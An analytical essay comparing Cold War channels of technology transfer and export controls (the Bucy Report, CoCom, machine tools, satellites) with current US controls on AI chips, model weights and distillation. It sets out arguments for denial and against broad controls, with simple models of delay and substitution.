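# How industrial know-how reached rival states, and what that implies for AI export controls

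## How production knowledge crosses borders and what an export control can reach

A state that buys a truck factory from a foreign company, with foreign engineers to train the workers, gets know-how that it would not get by buying trucks. Know-how is the practical knowledge needed to design, build and run a production process. The state can use it to make trucks for decades, and it can later set the trained workforce to making something the seller would have refused to sell.

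Governments have tried both to sell know-how and to withhold it. In the eighteenth century Britain banned the export of textile machinery, and several prominent Americans, encouraged by Alexander Hamilton, tried to get around the bans, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021). During the détente of the 1970s, the United States and its allies approved the export of major car and semiconductor plants to the Soviet Union, their main military rival, according to the National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls*. Today the United States restricts China's access to advanced chips on the ground that they could help it develop military systems that run on artificial intelligence (AI), according to *Export Controls* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. In each case the supplier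 had to judge whether it could keep know-how from a rival for long enough to matter.

### The channels

The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), which company executives and US officials wrote for the Pentagon, ranks 17 channels for transferring know-how in four industries: airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors. Turnkey factories came top and trade exhibits bottom, and channels ranked higher the more actively the owner of the know-how helped the recipient. The panel called the ranking "obviously arbitrary". It rests on the members' experience of such deals, not on a count of how many recipients mastered the process, though the four industry groups agreed closely. It also covers only companies' dealings, so it omits theft.

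When a firm sells a product, it willingly gives the buyer the product and its capabilities, but it transfers little know-how unless the sale includes detailed manuals or maintenance training. Even then, the knowledge is usually somewhat out of date, because it comes from the years when the firm designed the product.

A buyer can also reverse engineer a product, taking it apart to learn how to make it. Here the owner agreed to the sale but not to the copying. In the National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, a panel that reviewed intelligence on Soviet acquisitions judged reverse engineering generally unproductive for items such as dense semiconductor devices, because the ability to copy one depends more on the factory than on anything visible in the device. The copier does learn that a particular design worked, which saves some time on dead ends.

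A production machine, such as a grinder or a chip-printing tool, increases what an existing plant can produce but doesn't show how the product was designed. The owner consents to this sale too. Some machines matter far more than their price suggests. The Defense Science Board used the word "keystone" for a machine that completes a production line when everything else on the line is general-purpose equipment. The usual example is the precision ball-bearing grinder, which the Soviet Union bought legally. According to Brookings' *What the Cold War can teach Washington about Chinese tech tensions*, US defence secretary Caspar Weinberger blamed such sales in 1982 for more accurate Soviet missiles. Such claims are hard to check. The National Academies panel found that intelligence agencies could rarely say with much certainty that Western civilian technology had contributed substantially to a Soviet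 military development.

Licences and drawings transfer knowledge on paper. A licence here is a private contract, not the export licence that a government issues. A patent licence alone transfers almost no knowledge, since it only grants the right to make something, and the licensee has often already worked out how. A licence that comes with process details and years of teaching is one of the most effective channels. Both are called licences and both have the owner's consent, so the name of the contract is a poor guide to how much knowledge it transfers.

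A turnkey plant is a complete factory that a foreign supplier agrees to design, build and hand over ready to run, for a price. The buyer receives the machines, the layout and the operating routines, usually with training. Historians disagree about whether the buyer can then build another such plant without help.

Under a technical assistance contract, a foreign firm supplies designs, training and engineers for a fee. According to the Defense Science Board, when this sort of relationship succeeds, the recipient asks for specific information, applies it, runs into a new problem and asks again. The exchange normally continues for several years, until the recipient can show that it has the skill.

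A state can also bypass the firm and hire its engineers individually, gaining their knowledge and work habits. The engineers consent to this, but their former employer may not, and may not even know about it. A state can send its own people to train in foreign factories, laboratories or universities, and they return with skills and some idea of whom to ask for help. The hosts consent to the teaching, though perhaps not to every use the trainees' government later makes of it.

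The remaining channel is theft, which happens without the owner's consent. It moves documents, samples and machines small enough to smuggle. According to Soviet files that a KGB officer code-named Farewell passed to the West in 1981, the Soviet acquisition programme met more than 3,500 specific requests from industrial ministries for foreign hardware and documents between 1976 and 1980, and about 70 percent of the items fell under Western export controls. The figures include smuggling and open purchases as well as theft, and the National Academies panel warned that the officials who compiled them had reason to exaggerate their successes.

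### What people can write down, and who can use it

Some know-how is codified knowledge, recorded in drawings, manuals, software or files that anyone can copy without help from the people who wrote it. The rest is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and cannot fully write down. A thief who photographs a bread recipe gets the codified knowledge but not the baker's tacit sense of when the dough has been kneaded enough. Wallerstein's *The Historical Context of National Security Concerns About Science and Technology* notes that by the mid-1970s people in microelectronics spoke of production "recipes".

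The best everyday evidence that the tacit part is large comes from companies setting up factories in their own foreign subsidiaries. The National Academies panel observed that US firms doing this needed great care and considerable time to reproduce a product in quantity. They had every process detail and all the equipment, and nobody was withholding information from them.

The recipient's existing knowledge matters too. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) used the term for a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and put it to commercial use. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows, just as a student who has mastered algebra finds calculus easier. Their work was about companies, but the idea can be extended to a state's ability to use, adapt and improve technology acquired from elsewhere. The Defense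 Science Board had already listed much the same conditions for countries: a clear goal with money behind it, competent people on the spot, and an industry able to supply parts and instruments.

A firm builds absorptive capacity by doing its own research, running its own production and training its staff. Cohen and Levinthal argued that a firm that fails to invest early may shut itself out of a field for good. An embargo that keeps a rival from getting any practice could therefore have effects that outlast the embargo. But an embargo can also push the rival to do its own research, which builds absorptive capacity. Theory alone doesn't determine which effect is larger.

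### How an export control works

An export control consists of a list, a licence, an end-user check and a penalty. The US system is the most extensive. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces its rules for goods and knowledge with both civilian and military uses.

The list describes items by what they can do. In 1987 it had 128 pages and 240 entries. Some were very exact (one covered electrical pulse modulators above 20 megawatts of peak power), and others were deliberately vague, to cover new products not yet described. An exporter whose item is on the list for a given destination must apply for an export licence, which is government permission to send controlled items or knowledge to a foreign buyer. BIS shares the application with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, and each recommends approval, denial or return without action. If they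 disagree, the case goes up through a series of committees and can end with the President. The steps below the President have a 90-day limit, according to the Congressional Research Service.

For the end-user check, officials look into the buyer before granting a licence, and they may visit after delivery to see whether the goods are where they should be. BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign companies and people whose purchases it restricts, and it can require a licence for an item that is not on the control list if the buyer or the purpose worries it. The weak point is diversion, in which buyers use middlemen or false declarations to get controlled goods to a forbidden user. The National Academies panel described a West German dealer, Richard Mueller, who reportedly had more than 75 firms at one point. In 1983 he used fronts in South Africa and West Germany to buy seven advanced computers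 for the Soviet Union. The authorities seized much of the equipment, but some of it arrived. Checking is labour-intensive, and BIS is small. GAO counted 585 funded positions there in 2024, 247 of them in export enforcement.

Each criminal violation of the US rules can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Civil fines can reach twice the value of the deal, and BIS can take away a company's right to export. In February 2026 a senior BIS official pointed to recent multimillion-dollar fines against Cadence, Exyte and Applied Materials and to indictments for smuggling AI chips, according to the Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls* (2026).

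One government's export controls have limited effect when other countries make the same goods. That is why the United States and its allies jointly restricted strategic exports to communist states from 1949 to 1994, through the Coordinating Committee, or CoCom.

### From goods to knowledge and people

The 1940 law that began the modern US system let the President stop exports of munitions, machinery, tools and materials. Congress added "technical data" in 1942, and over the following decades officials worked out how much that phrase could cover. In February 1980 the government told the organisers of a conference on bubble memory, a type of computer storage, that they needed an export licence to admit scientists from communist countries. Wallerstein places the episode just after the Export Administration Act of 1979, which shifted the law's emphasis from goods to technologies. That shift was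 in line with the Defense Science Board panel's argument that know-how matters more than products.

By 1987, an "export" of technical data included letting a foreign visitor look over US equipment, discussing it with a foreigner, and using abroad technical experience gained in the United States. Today's definition of technology, which the Pentagon's export control office (DTSA) reprints in *Technology Definitions*, covers the information necessary to develop, produce, use or repair an item. That information can come from a blueprint, a computer file, a conversation or what a visitor sees. BIS's *What is a deemed export?* also defines sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign person inside the United States as an export.

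According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the rules follow US-origin items anywhere in the world. They can also apply to a chipmaking machine built abroad if it contains even one US-origin chip of a specified type and is going to a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. They do not cover published information, the results of fundamental research, ordinary university courses or the contents of open patents. Encryption source code is outside the rules when printed in a book but generally remains subject to them when stored on a disk.

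The practical limit of export controls matters more than the legal ones. An export control requires the owner of goods or knowledge to get permission before selling or teaching. It therefore applies most directly to transfers the owner agrees to, such as product sales, machines, drawings, turnkey plants and technical assistance. It is less effective when an engineer changes jobs, because the government may never hear of the move. Spies take knowledge without applying for a licence, and the National Academies panel, which thought espionage was the most valuable channel for the Soviet military, said export controls are not a solution to it.

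### What an AI developer needs

A company that builds AI models needs chips and skilled staff, as well as data and electricity. Its chip supplier needs machines to make the chips, and the finished model is a file of weights. A rival state could try to obtain any of these.

AI chips are processors that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Developers link thousands of them together, and the resulting processing capacity, called compute, largely determines how big a model they can train and how many users they can serve. Making the chips takes a factory full of specialised machines that print and etch circuits too fine to see. Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. They start close to random, and training adjusts them repeatedly to improve the model's outputs. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file, fairly ordinary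 software and enough chips can run the model without repeating the training or understanding how the developers did it. The staff are the researchers and engineers who know which experiments to try and how to keep a long training run from failing.

Each of these has a historical counterpart, at least on the surface. A chip resembles the truck, a finished product that can be used but reveals little about how to make it. A chipmaking machine resembles the ball-bearing grinder, and staff resemble the engineers whom states hired and the trainees they sent abroad. Weights fit their counterpart less well. They are codified, like a stolen drawing, but someone who steals a drawing of a truck still has to build the truck, whereas a copy of the weights is already the working model.

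These pairings should be tested against the record, and there are already reasons to doubt them. A chip is a finished product to the firm that sells it, but an AI developer uses it as a production machine to make models. It is also unclear how much of the skill in training a model is tacit, since researchers publish so much and so much of the work is itself software.

People draw three different conclusions from this record about what a supplier should do. Advocates of denial argue that it should withhold the most important goods and know-how, because even a temporary lead over a rival is worth having. Critics of broad controls argue that rivals evade them and build substitutes sooner than they otherwise would, so a government should control only a few things and guard them well. Advocates of controlled sales argue that the supplier should sell the product but withhold the means of making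 it, so that the rival remains dependent on the supplier.

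## The case for denial: controls buy time

Advocates of denial argue that a control will delay a rival in getting a technology, and that the supplier can do something valuable in the meantime. They rarely claim that it will keep the technology from the rival for good. The delay gives the supplier lead time, which is how far ahead it is in the technology. The case for denial therefore depends on how many months a control gains and how valuable those months are.

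### The Bucy Report

The 1976 Defense Science Board study is better known as the Bucy Report, after its chairman, J. Fred Bucy, an executive vice president of the chipmaker Texas Instruments. Many of its contributors came from companies that sold the technology in question, including Boeing, General Electric and Intel. The report's main finding was that control of design and manufacturing know-how is vital to US technological superiority, and that everything else is secondary.

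One reason was that a country with know-how can build on it for years. Another was that a government can stop computer shipments to a buyer who misuses them, but it can't take back what the buyer's engineers have learned. The panel also doubted that companies would protect know-how themselves. In three of the four industries it studied, some firms sold know-how that their competitors considered proprietary, because they needed the cash or hoped for exclusive access to a state-controlled market. Only the US jet engine makers, who were few and had long development cycles, held back.

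The panel's ranking of channels, from turnkey factories down to trade exhibits, reflects this. All four industry groups gave joint ventures, licences with extensive teaching, and technical exchanges with continuing contact the same top mark as turnkey factories. Training came close behind, followed by machines supplied with know-how, engineering documents, consulting, and licences with a little know-how. Machines without know-how ranked lower, roughly level with commercial visits. Licences for patents alone, product sales without maintenance data, and sales literature came near the bottom. The panel marked the top of the chart "tight control" and the bottom "decontrol".

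Government officials received more than 200 licence applications a day and appeared to give them all equal emphasis, so they spent most of their time on products. The Bucy Report's panel wanted them to approve most product sales quickly and concentrate on detailed design and manufacturing instruction, keystone machines, and products that come with sophisticated operating or maintenance knowledge. Critics of broad controls can therefore also cite the report.

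This advice can support controls on AI chips, even though they are products. The panel wanted officials to judge a product by what it enables the user to do, regardless of what the buyer promises about its use, and by that test an AI chip counts as a production machine. The panel made a similar point about large computers, which give a country trained programmers and technicians whom it can later move to military work.

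Bucy's panel called lead time "extremely perishable". The leading country advances only by its own work, while the follower also picks up what has become common knowledge. When both countries are improving the same technology step by step, the gap narrows regardless of controls, and officials can only decide how long to delay a sale. When the leader has made a conceptual jump, few people understand the new method, so the leader can protect it for longer. The panel therefore recommended denying anything that would be a revolutionary advance for the recipient, and said officials could approve evolutionary advances. It illustrated this argument with curves that had no numbers, and didn't estimate how many months any actual control had gained. Later researchers have tried to measure the Cold War delays.

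### What a delay is worth

If a rival needs 24 months at its present pace to reach some capability, and controls cut that pace to 80 percent, it will instead need 24 / 0.8 = 30 months, 6 months longer. In general, controls delay the rival by T × (1/p − 1) months, where T is the number of months it would have needed without them and p is the fraction of its pace that it keeps.

That formula assumes that the controls start at once and work equally well until the end, which is generous. Other assumptions give smaller gains:

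| Rival's pace | Months needed | Months gained |
|---|---|---|
| Full pace, no controls | 24 | 0 |
| 80 percent throughout | 30 | 6 |
| Full pace for a year, then 80 percent | 27 | 3 |
| 80 percent for a year, then full pace again | 26.4 | 2.4 |
| 80 percent for a year, then 120 percent | 24 | 0 |

The last row shows the outcome that critics of denial worry about. If a year of controls pushes the rival into building substitutes, and these make it 20 percent faster than it would otherwise have been, the supplier's gain is gone by month 24. After that, the supplier is worse off than if it had sold.

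How much a 6-month delay matters depends on the length of the critical period, the time during which it matters greatly that one side has the capability and the other doesn't. Suppose an AI model can find and exploit security holes in software, and both sides would have had it at the same time without controls. If defenders need one year to repair their most important systems, a 6-month delay lets them finish half the work before the rival can attack, but if they need ten years, it lets them finish only 5 percent.

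*2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports that selected partners received the company's Mythos Preview model in April 2026, and that the Firefox browser's developers then fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into American infrastructure. The Firefox figure suggests that even a few months' head start can be useful, at least to defenders who get access to the model.

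### When AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the critical period is short and has already begun. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis of US technology controls, this process is a matter of degree. AI companies have used AI to write code for years, while "full" self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention, isn't yet possible but may be close.

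Anthropic argues that an advantage in compute grows because researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better training methods. The company with more chips therefore finds more improvements. As models do more of the research, better models also find improvements faster.

Extending the earlier example shows how much this matters. Suppose the leader works at full pace, the rival works at 80 percent of that pace, and the capability is an AI that doubles the speed of AI research. The leader gets it at month 24, when the rival is 4.8 months of work behind. The rival gets it at month 30. By then the leader, working at double speed, has done another 12 months' worth of work, and the rival is that far behind. The lead has grown much less in calendar time. The rival reaches the leader's month-30 position at about month 37.5, so it is 7.5 months behind, up from 6. But during those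 months the leader's models are much further ahead than a 6-month lead would once have put them.

This works only if the leader can keep its research tools and findings to itself. If the rival could use the same AI from month 24, the gap at month 30 would be 7.2 months of work instead of 12. Anthropic reports that Chinese developers already use US models to speed up their own research. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* similarly observes that each country quickly picks up or steals most of the other's advances. The compounding argument therefore supports restricting access to the best models at least as much as restricting chips.

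People also disagree about how fast the change will be. For Rhodium Group, the main question is whether full AI self-improvement would give the front-runner a decisive lead or have gradual effects. Amodei put the window in which AI will matter most geopolitically at three to five years, in a passage quoted in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. A 6-month delay is only 10 to 17 percent of that window.

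Anthropic wants a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. If the two sides started level and the rival had 24 months to go, controls would have to cut the rival's pace to two-thirds for a 12-month lead and to half for a 24-month lead. US companies start ahead, so they need a somewhat smaller slowdown, but this calculation helps explain why Anthropic asks for so much. It wants the government to stop chip smuggling, end Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, and act against distillation, the training of one AI model on the outputs of another. According to Rhodium Group, a BIS rule of November 2026 closed the data centre loophole.

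### Slowing the rival in order to slow down

Amodei also wants to use some of the lead for safety. He argues that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. This is usually called "pacing the frontier", a phrase from an open letter that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed in 2026. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level appear in a given jurisdiction.

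*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises Amodei's argument that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, since Chinese projects could pull ahead if they slowed by more. Export controls that delay the Chinese projects lengthen the lead and so allow a longer slowdown. For example, if controls delay a rival by 6 months, a company that would otherwise have been level with it could spend those months testing and correcting a model and still finish no later than the rival. Anthropic expects that, without a lead, companies will release models before taking prudent safety measures and governments will put off regulation for fear of falling behind.

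Advocates of controls tend to overlook that if a company uses 6 months of its lead for safety tests, those months are no longer available for repairing its country's software before the rival can attack, or for deterrence. In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, the United States is 12 to 24 months ahead and its lead is growing. That would leave room for some caution, but the more of the lead companies used for it, the less of the promised security advantage would remain.

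It's also unclear that a rival would overtake a leader who slowed down alone. The need for coordination rests on that premise, according to *America First*, a newsletter post on whether the United States could pace AI by itself. Anthropic says Chinese companies have stayed close to US ones in large part by distilling US models and using American chips. If so, a US slowdown would slow the companies that copy US models, and the United States could safely slow down by more than its current lead. It's hard to say how much more, because Anthropic also describes Chinese AI researchers as world-class.

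Amodei's position is less absolute than the slogan that the US can't slow down because of China. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), who wants stronger safety measures than Anthropic does, reports that Amodei argues the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions now.

### What has to be true

Denying a rival a technology gains little if the rival can easily replace it. Anthropic sees little evidence that China's chip programme will challenge the US and its allies, and points out that Beijing's big investments began years before the controls. Rhodium Group's scenarios suggest that China's own chipmaking will matter more over time. Even with strict enforcement, the US advantage in compute in 2030 ranges from 5-fold to 17-fold in these scenarios, depending on how well Chinese chipmakers do.

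The record on AI models is awkward for advocates of controls. According to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, the gap between the best US and Chinese models shrank from an estimated 12–14 months to two or three while the United States steadily tightened controls. In May 2026 Anthropic estimated the gap at several months or more, and by July it was warning that Chinese companies were closing it rapidly through distillation (Seth 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Advocates can answer that the controls leaked and that the gap would have closed sooner without them. That may well be true, though nobody can observe what would have happened without controls. But if it is true, the benefit of future controls depends on enforcing them much better than past ones. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it competes with Chinese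 open-source models, as the Tsinghua University researcher Xiao Qian pointed out (Stan 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

Suppliers also have to act together, because in the arithmetic above a single willing seller of an equivalent item can bring the rival back to full pace. Bucy's panel thought CoCom was essential but already weakening. Some members saw less need for strict controls and more profit in sales, and some had laws that covered products but not technical data. The panel proposed cutting off know-how to any member that let it reach communist states, and giving neutral countries such as Sweden and Switzerland only what the United States would give communist states directly. For the most critical technologies, it advised keeping know-how in the United States rather than relying on CoCom to contain it. The United States can't fully do that today,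 because the companies whose technology goes into advanced chips are spread across the United States, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands.

### What the time is for

Even if all of this holds, a delay helps only if the supplier uses the time. A supplier that gains 6 months and does nothing with them will face the same rival capability half a year later.

Amodei once found this objection convincing. He writes that pausing AI made little sense in 2023, because models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. Studying AI risks on those models, he says, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models. An extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could, in his view, greatly reduce the danger if researchers spent it on alignment,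 the work of making models behave as intended.

Amodei also proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators access like that of employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek an arrangement with China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he added proposals for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but still insisted that the United States maintain its export controls. Anthropic has started working with outside evaluators, and Amodei disclosed a training delay at the company, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

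This plan is a good answer to the claim that nothing useful can be done with more time, but it doesn't show that governments and companies will carry it out. Most of it needs laws or agreements that one company can't supply. In another essay, Amodei listed chip export controls among the measures that preserve options for later, and conceded that they are not enough.

The Bucy panel wanted the United States to use the time differently, by keeping up a vigorous research effort so that new advances would replace the lead as it wore away. That means using the time to go faster, while Amodei wants to use it to go more slowly. Either aim can justify the same chip control, but someone who supports the control for the sake of safety should care a lot about which one the government and the AI companies choose.

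In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) suggests using controls as a bargaining tool. He expects China to refuse any pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and wants the United States to secure a mutual agreement by threatening to throttle trade. The threat works only if Beijing believes Washington would ease off in return for a deal, which is hard to reconcile with locking in a lead. The Chinese technology commentator Xiang Ligang similarly complained that Amodei asks for China's cooperation while trying to widen the American advantage.

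A large lead could also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from the research group FP Analytics that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became lasting. In that case, the controls would have shortened the time available for safety work.

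## The case against broad controls: they are evaded and speed up substitutes

Most critics of broad controls accept that a delay can be worth having, but they doubt that governments can sustain one for long, and they think a rival that can't buy foreign goods learns to make its own. Lind and Mastanduno (2025) develop both points from the history of CoCom in *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Texas National Security Review). They argue that CoCom ran into serious trouble even though it operated under better conditions than today's controls on China.

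### What went wrong with CoCom

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described the controls on China as a high fence around a small yard, meaning strict rules for a few items and open trade in the rest. Lind and Mastanduno reply that the list of controlled items grows. American officials wanted a narrow embargo on the Soviet Union too, but most technology that strengthens a country's industry also helps its military, so each crisis gave them reason to control more. The Bucy Report was partly meant to speed up product sales, but its emphasis on know-how helped to widen the controls. Officials can often tell a military product from a civilian one, but the same manufacturing know-how serves both.

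Politics also led to broader controls. Presidents Carter and Reagan restricted exports to punish Soviet behaviour that had little to do with the goods, such as the trial of a dissident. Members of Congress publicised sales that seemed to have helped the Soviet army, so officials became more cautious. In the 1980s the Pentagon insisted on controlling personal computers that were on sale almost everywhere.

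The controls on China have grown as well. In October 2023 the Biden administration extended licence requirements for chips to 43 more countries, and in December 2024 it added 24 types of chipmaking equipment and the fast memory that AI chips need. An official from that administration told Lind and Mastanduno that keeping the controls narrow was a daily fight, because the Pentagon and other agencies pressed to expand them.

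Critics of broad controls argue that lengthening a control list weakens enforcement, because officials have more applications to judge and foreign firms lose more sales by complying. CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its list was narrow, and its members sought thousands of exceptions a year in the 1970s. But this record supports the argument less than it appears to. Members seem to have sought exceptions mainly because détente had made sales respectable, not because the list had become too long.

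Lind and Mastanduno also argue that buyers evade export controls. The Soviet Union stole goods, smuggled them and bought them through third countries, and Chinese buyers do much the same. US officials have said that a buyer can set up a shell company within days, while investigators may need years to uncover it, if they ever do. AI chips are easy to hide because they usually fit in a shoebox.

The last part of the argument is that allies quarrel over controls and defect from them. After the Polish government declared martial law in 1981, the United States imposed sanctions that also bound European companies working on a Soviet pipeline. European governments told their companies to ignore the sanctions and fulfil their contracts. Defection can also spread between suppliers. Japan's Toshiba sold the Soviet Union banned milling machines after learning that French firms were selling similar ones.

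These problems make each other worse. A longer control list gives allies more reason to ignore violations, so Washington applies U.S. law to their companies, and the companies respond by redesigning their products to avoid American parts.

### Why China is a harder target

In Lind and Mastanduno's account, the Soviet Union obtained much of the technology it wanted but failed to use it well. Soviet managers had to meet production quotas, and trying a new process put the quota at risk. In one episode they take from the economist Philip Hanson, plant managers had a British supplier rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three turns counterclockwise. Chinese companies, which compete for customers at home and abroad, have a much better record with foreign technology. They now make about 80 percent of the world's lithium-ion batteries and a similar share of its exported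 solar cells.

The Hoover Institution's *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China* accepts that China absorbs American technology better than the Soviet Union did, but finds that similar organisational problems still hold back China's own innovation and the spread of imported technology. China's success in solar cells and batteries does not rule this out, because a few industries can succeed while technology spreads poorly through the rest.

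The Soviet bloc accounted for at most 10 percent of CoCom members' trade, while China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China also supplies most of the world's gallium, germanium and graphite, and has repeatedly restricted exports of such minerals in response to US controls. In 2025 the Trump administration restricted sales of chip design software and of Nvidia's H20, an AI chip built to comply with earlier rules. By August it had reversed both decisions, reportedly in return for easier access to Chinese minerals.

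Allies also have less reason to join controls on China than they had to join CoCom. Soviet forces threatened most CoCom members directly, but Chinese forces do not threaten the Netherlands, which makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Washington negotiates with each government separately, and Chinese firms have used the months between American and allied announcements to stockpile equipment.

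Lind and Mastanduno nevertheless oppose a formal successor to CoCom, because it would force countries such as South Korea to choose sides, and some might refuse. They also note that controls on a chokepoint work best in the short term, before the target adapts. Advocates of denial could accept nearly all of this. Lind and Mastanduno have strong reason to worry about controls that weaken over time because they expect a contest lasting decades, while Amodei can tolerate some weakening because he thinks the next three to five years matter most.

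### What controls did to American industry

In an essay for CEPA, a transatlantic policy institute, the former US official James Lewis argues that export controls have repeatedly damaged the American industries whose lead they were supposed to protect. His six cases are machine tools, communications satellites, encryption software, high-performance processors, imaging satellites and drones. In each, he says, officials underestimated how quickly foreigners would find a substitute. When the United States refused to sell drones to Turkey, for example, Turkey built its own, which now compete with American ones.

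Lewis's machine-tool example is weak. He writes that the United States tightened its controls after imported tools had helped the Soviet Union make quieter submarine propellers, and that the tighter controls drove American toolmakers out of business. But the propeller affair became public in 1987. *Adaptation to Change in the U.S. Machine Tool Industry* (Alexander, 1990), a study for the research organisation RAND, shows that the industry had already lost much of its home market by then. Imports rose from about 10 percent of American machine-tool purchases in the mid-1970s to 25 percent in 1981 and 50 percent in 1986.

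Earlier controls cost American firms sales. In 1982 they shipped the Soviet Union 12 machines worth $1.3 million, while West Germany was selling the Soviet bloc $350 million to $500 million worth a year. Alexander estimated the loss at $75 million to $80 million a year, or roughly 3.5 percent of the industry's shipments, assuming that American firms would otherwise have had the same share of the bloc's imports as of world trade, about 5 percent. If they had instead kept the 10 percent share they reached during détente, the loss would have been a little more than twice as large, still under a tenth of shipments.

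Alexander put more weight on a recession, an overvalued dollar, a long decline in demand, and above all Japanese firms that sold small, cheap, computer-controlled machines to small workshops. He admitted that he couldn't fully explain why American firms responded so weakly. According to *The Decline of the U.S. Machine-Tool Industry* (Finegold, Brendley and colleagues, 1994), the United States was the world's largest machine-tool producer at the start of the 1980s, but by the end of the decade it made less than half as much as Japanese and German firms.

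Better evidence for Lewis's argument comes from a later period. Watts, Bolton and Miller (2009), in *Critical Technology Assessment of Five Axis Simultaneous Control Machine Tools*, surveyed American makers of advanced cutting machines for BIS. Three-quarters said that export controls hurt them, and together they estimated $95.8 million in lost sales between 2005 and 2008, $65 million of it at a single company. American firms waited about three and a half months on average for a licence to export to China, while Swiss firms waited two to four weeks. Some European competitors advertised that their customers could avoid the American process. China was already making some machines of comparable accuracy, so the controls were costing American firms sales without keeping such machines from China.

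In 1998 Congress put commercial satellites back under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's strict rules for weapons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014) repeats the figures critics usually cite: the American share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63 percent in 1996–98 to 41 percent in 2002–05, and firms lost an estimated $588 million a year in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006. The French company Alcatel marketed an "ITAR-free" satellite, and The Space Review, an online space journal, reports that Alcatel's market share rose from around 10 percent in 1998 to over 20 percent in 2004.

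Hoffner (2020), in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, reports that the American share was back near its old level by 2009 and reached 69 percent in 2013, while satellites were still under the arms rules. The industry books a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, often three or more years after the order, so much of the 63 percent came from satellites ordered in the early 1990s, when the arms rules also applied. The collapse of the dot-com boom explains part of the later dip. The best-selling "ITAR-free" model turned out to contain American parts that suppliers had exported without the right licences.

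Controls therefore reduced both industries' sales and gave their competitors a selling point, but they didn't decide the fate of either. Lewis's encryption case suggests that the damage can be reversed. By his account, American software firms were losing ground until the government lifted its restrictions in 1999, and they later came to dominate the market. In fast-moving fields, a government that notices the harm can sometimes undo it, but it is much harder to dislodge a foreign industry that has grown up in the meantime.

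### A guaranteed market

The substitution argument is that banning chip exports to a rival gives its chipmakers the customers they need to improve. A new chipmaker needs customers who will accept a worse product, and few will do so while they can buy a better foreign chip. A ban makes them buy the domestic one. Their orders then pay for research, give the chipmaker manufacturing experience, and encourage programmers to write software for its chips.

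Investors seem to believe that controls speed up substitutes. *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026), from the Chinese business news service Yicai Global, describes a surge in the shares of companies that supply China's AI chip industry about two weeks after BIS closed the data centre loophole, as investors bet that developers would switch to domestic chips. But share prices reflect expected profits, and a protected chipmaker can be very profitable without catching up technologically.

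In the short term, controls set Chinese firms back. In *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over*, Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) report that Tencent and Alibaba warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans. The question is whether and when Chinese firms' later gains outweigh these early losses.

Suppose that a rival adds 100 units of compute this year, using both foreign and domestic chips, and that the amount it adds grows by 50 percent a year. Controls cut this year's addition to 40 units, but the guaranteed market for domestic chips raises growth to 80 percent a year.

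| Year | Compute added, no controls | Compute added, controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40 |
| 1 | 150 | 72 |
| 2 | 225 | 130 |
| 3 | 338 | 233 |
| 4 | 506 | 420 |
| 5 | 759 | 756 |
| 6 | 1,139 | 1,360 |

For five years the rival is behind where it would have been without controls. After that it is ahead of where it would have been, though it may still not have caught up with the supplier.

If s is the share of compute that the rival keeps at the start, and r is its yearly growth factor under controls divided by its growth factor without them, the lines cross after ln(1/s) / ln(r) years. Here s is 0.4 and r is 1.8/1.5 = 1.2, which gives 5.0 years. If the controls had cut the rival only to 70 units, with the same boost to growth, the lines would have crossed after 2 years. With the original cut but half the boost, or growth of 65 percent, they would have crossed after 9.6 years, and with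 no boost they would never cross.

The size of the boost is the hardest to estimate, and the result depends heavily on it. The boost also has to last. A domestic chip industry can grow by 80 percent a year only while it can get the machines to expand its factories, so controls on those machines could delay or prevent the crossing.

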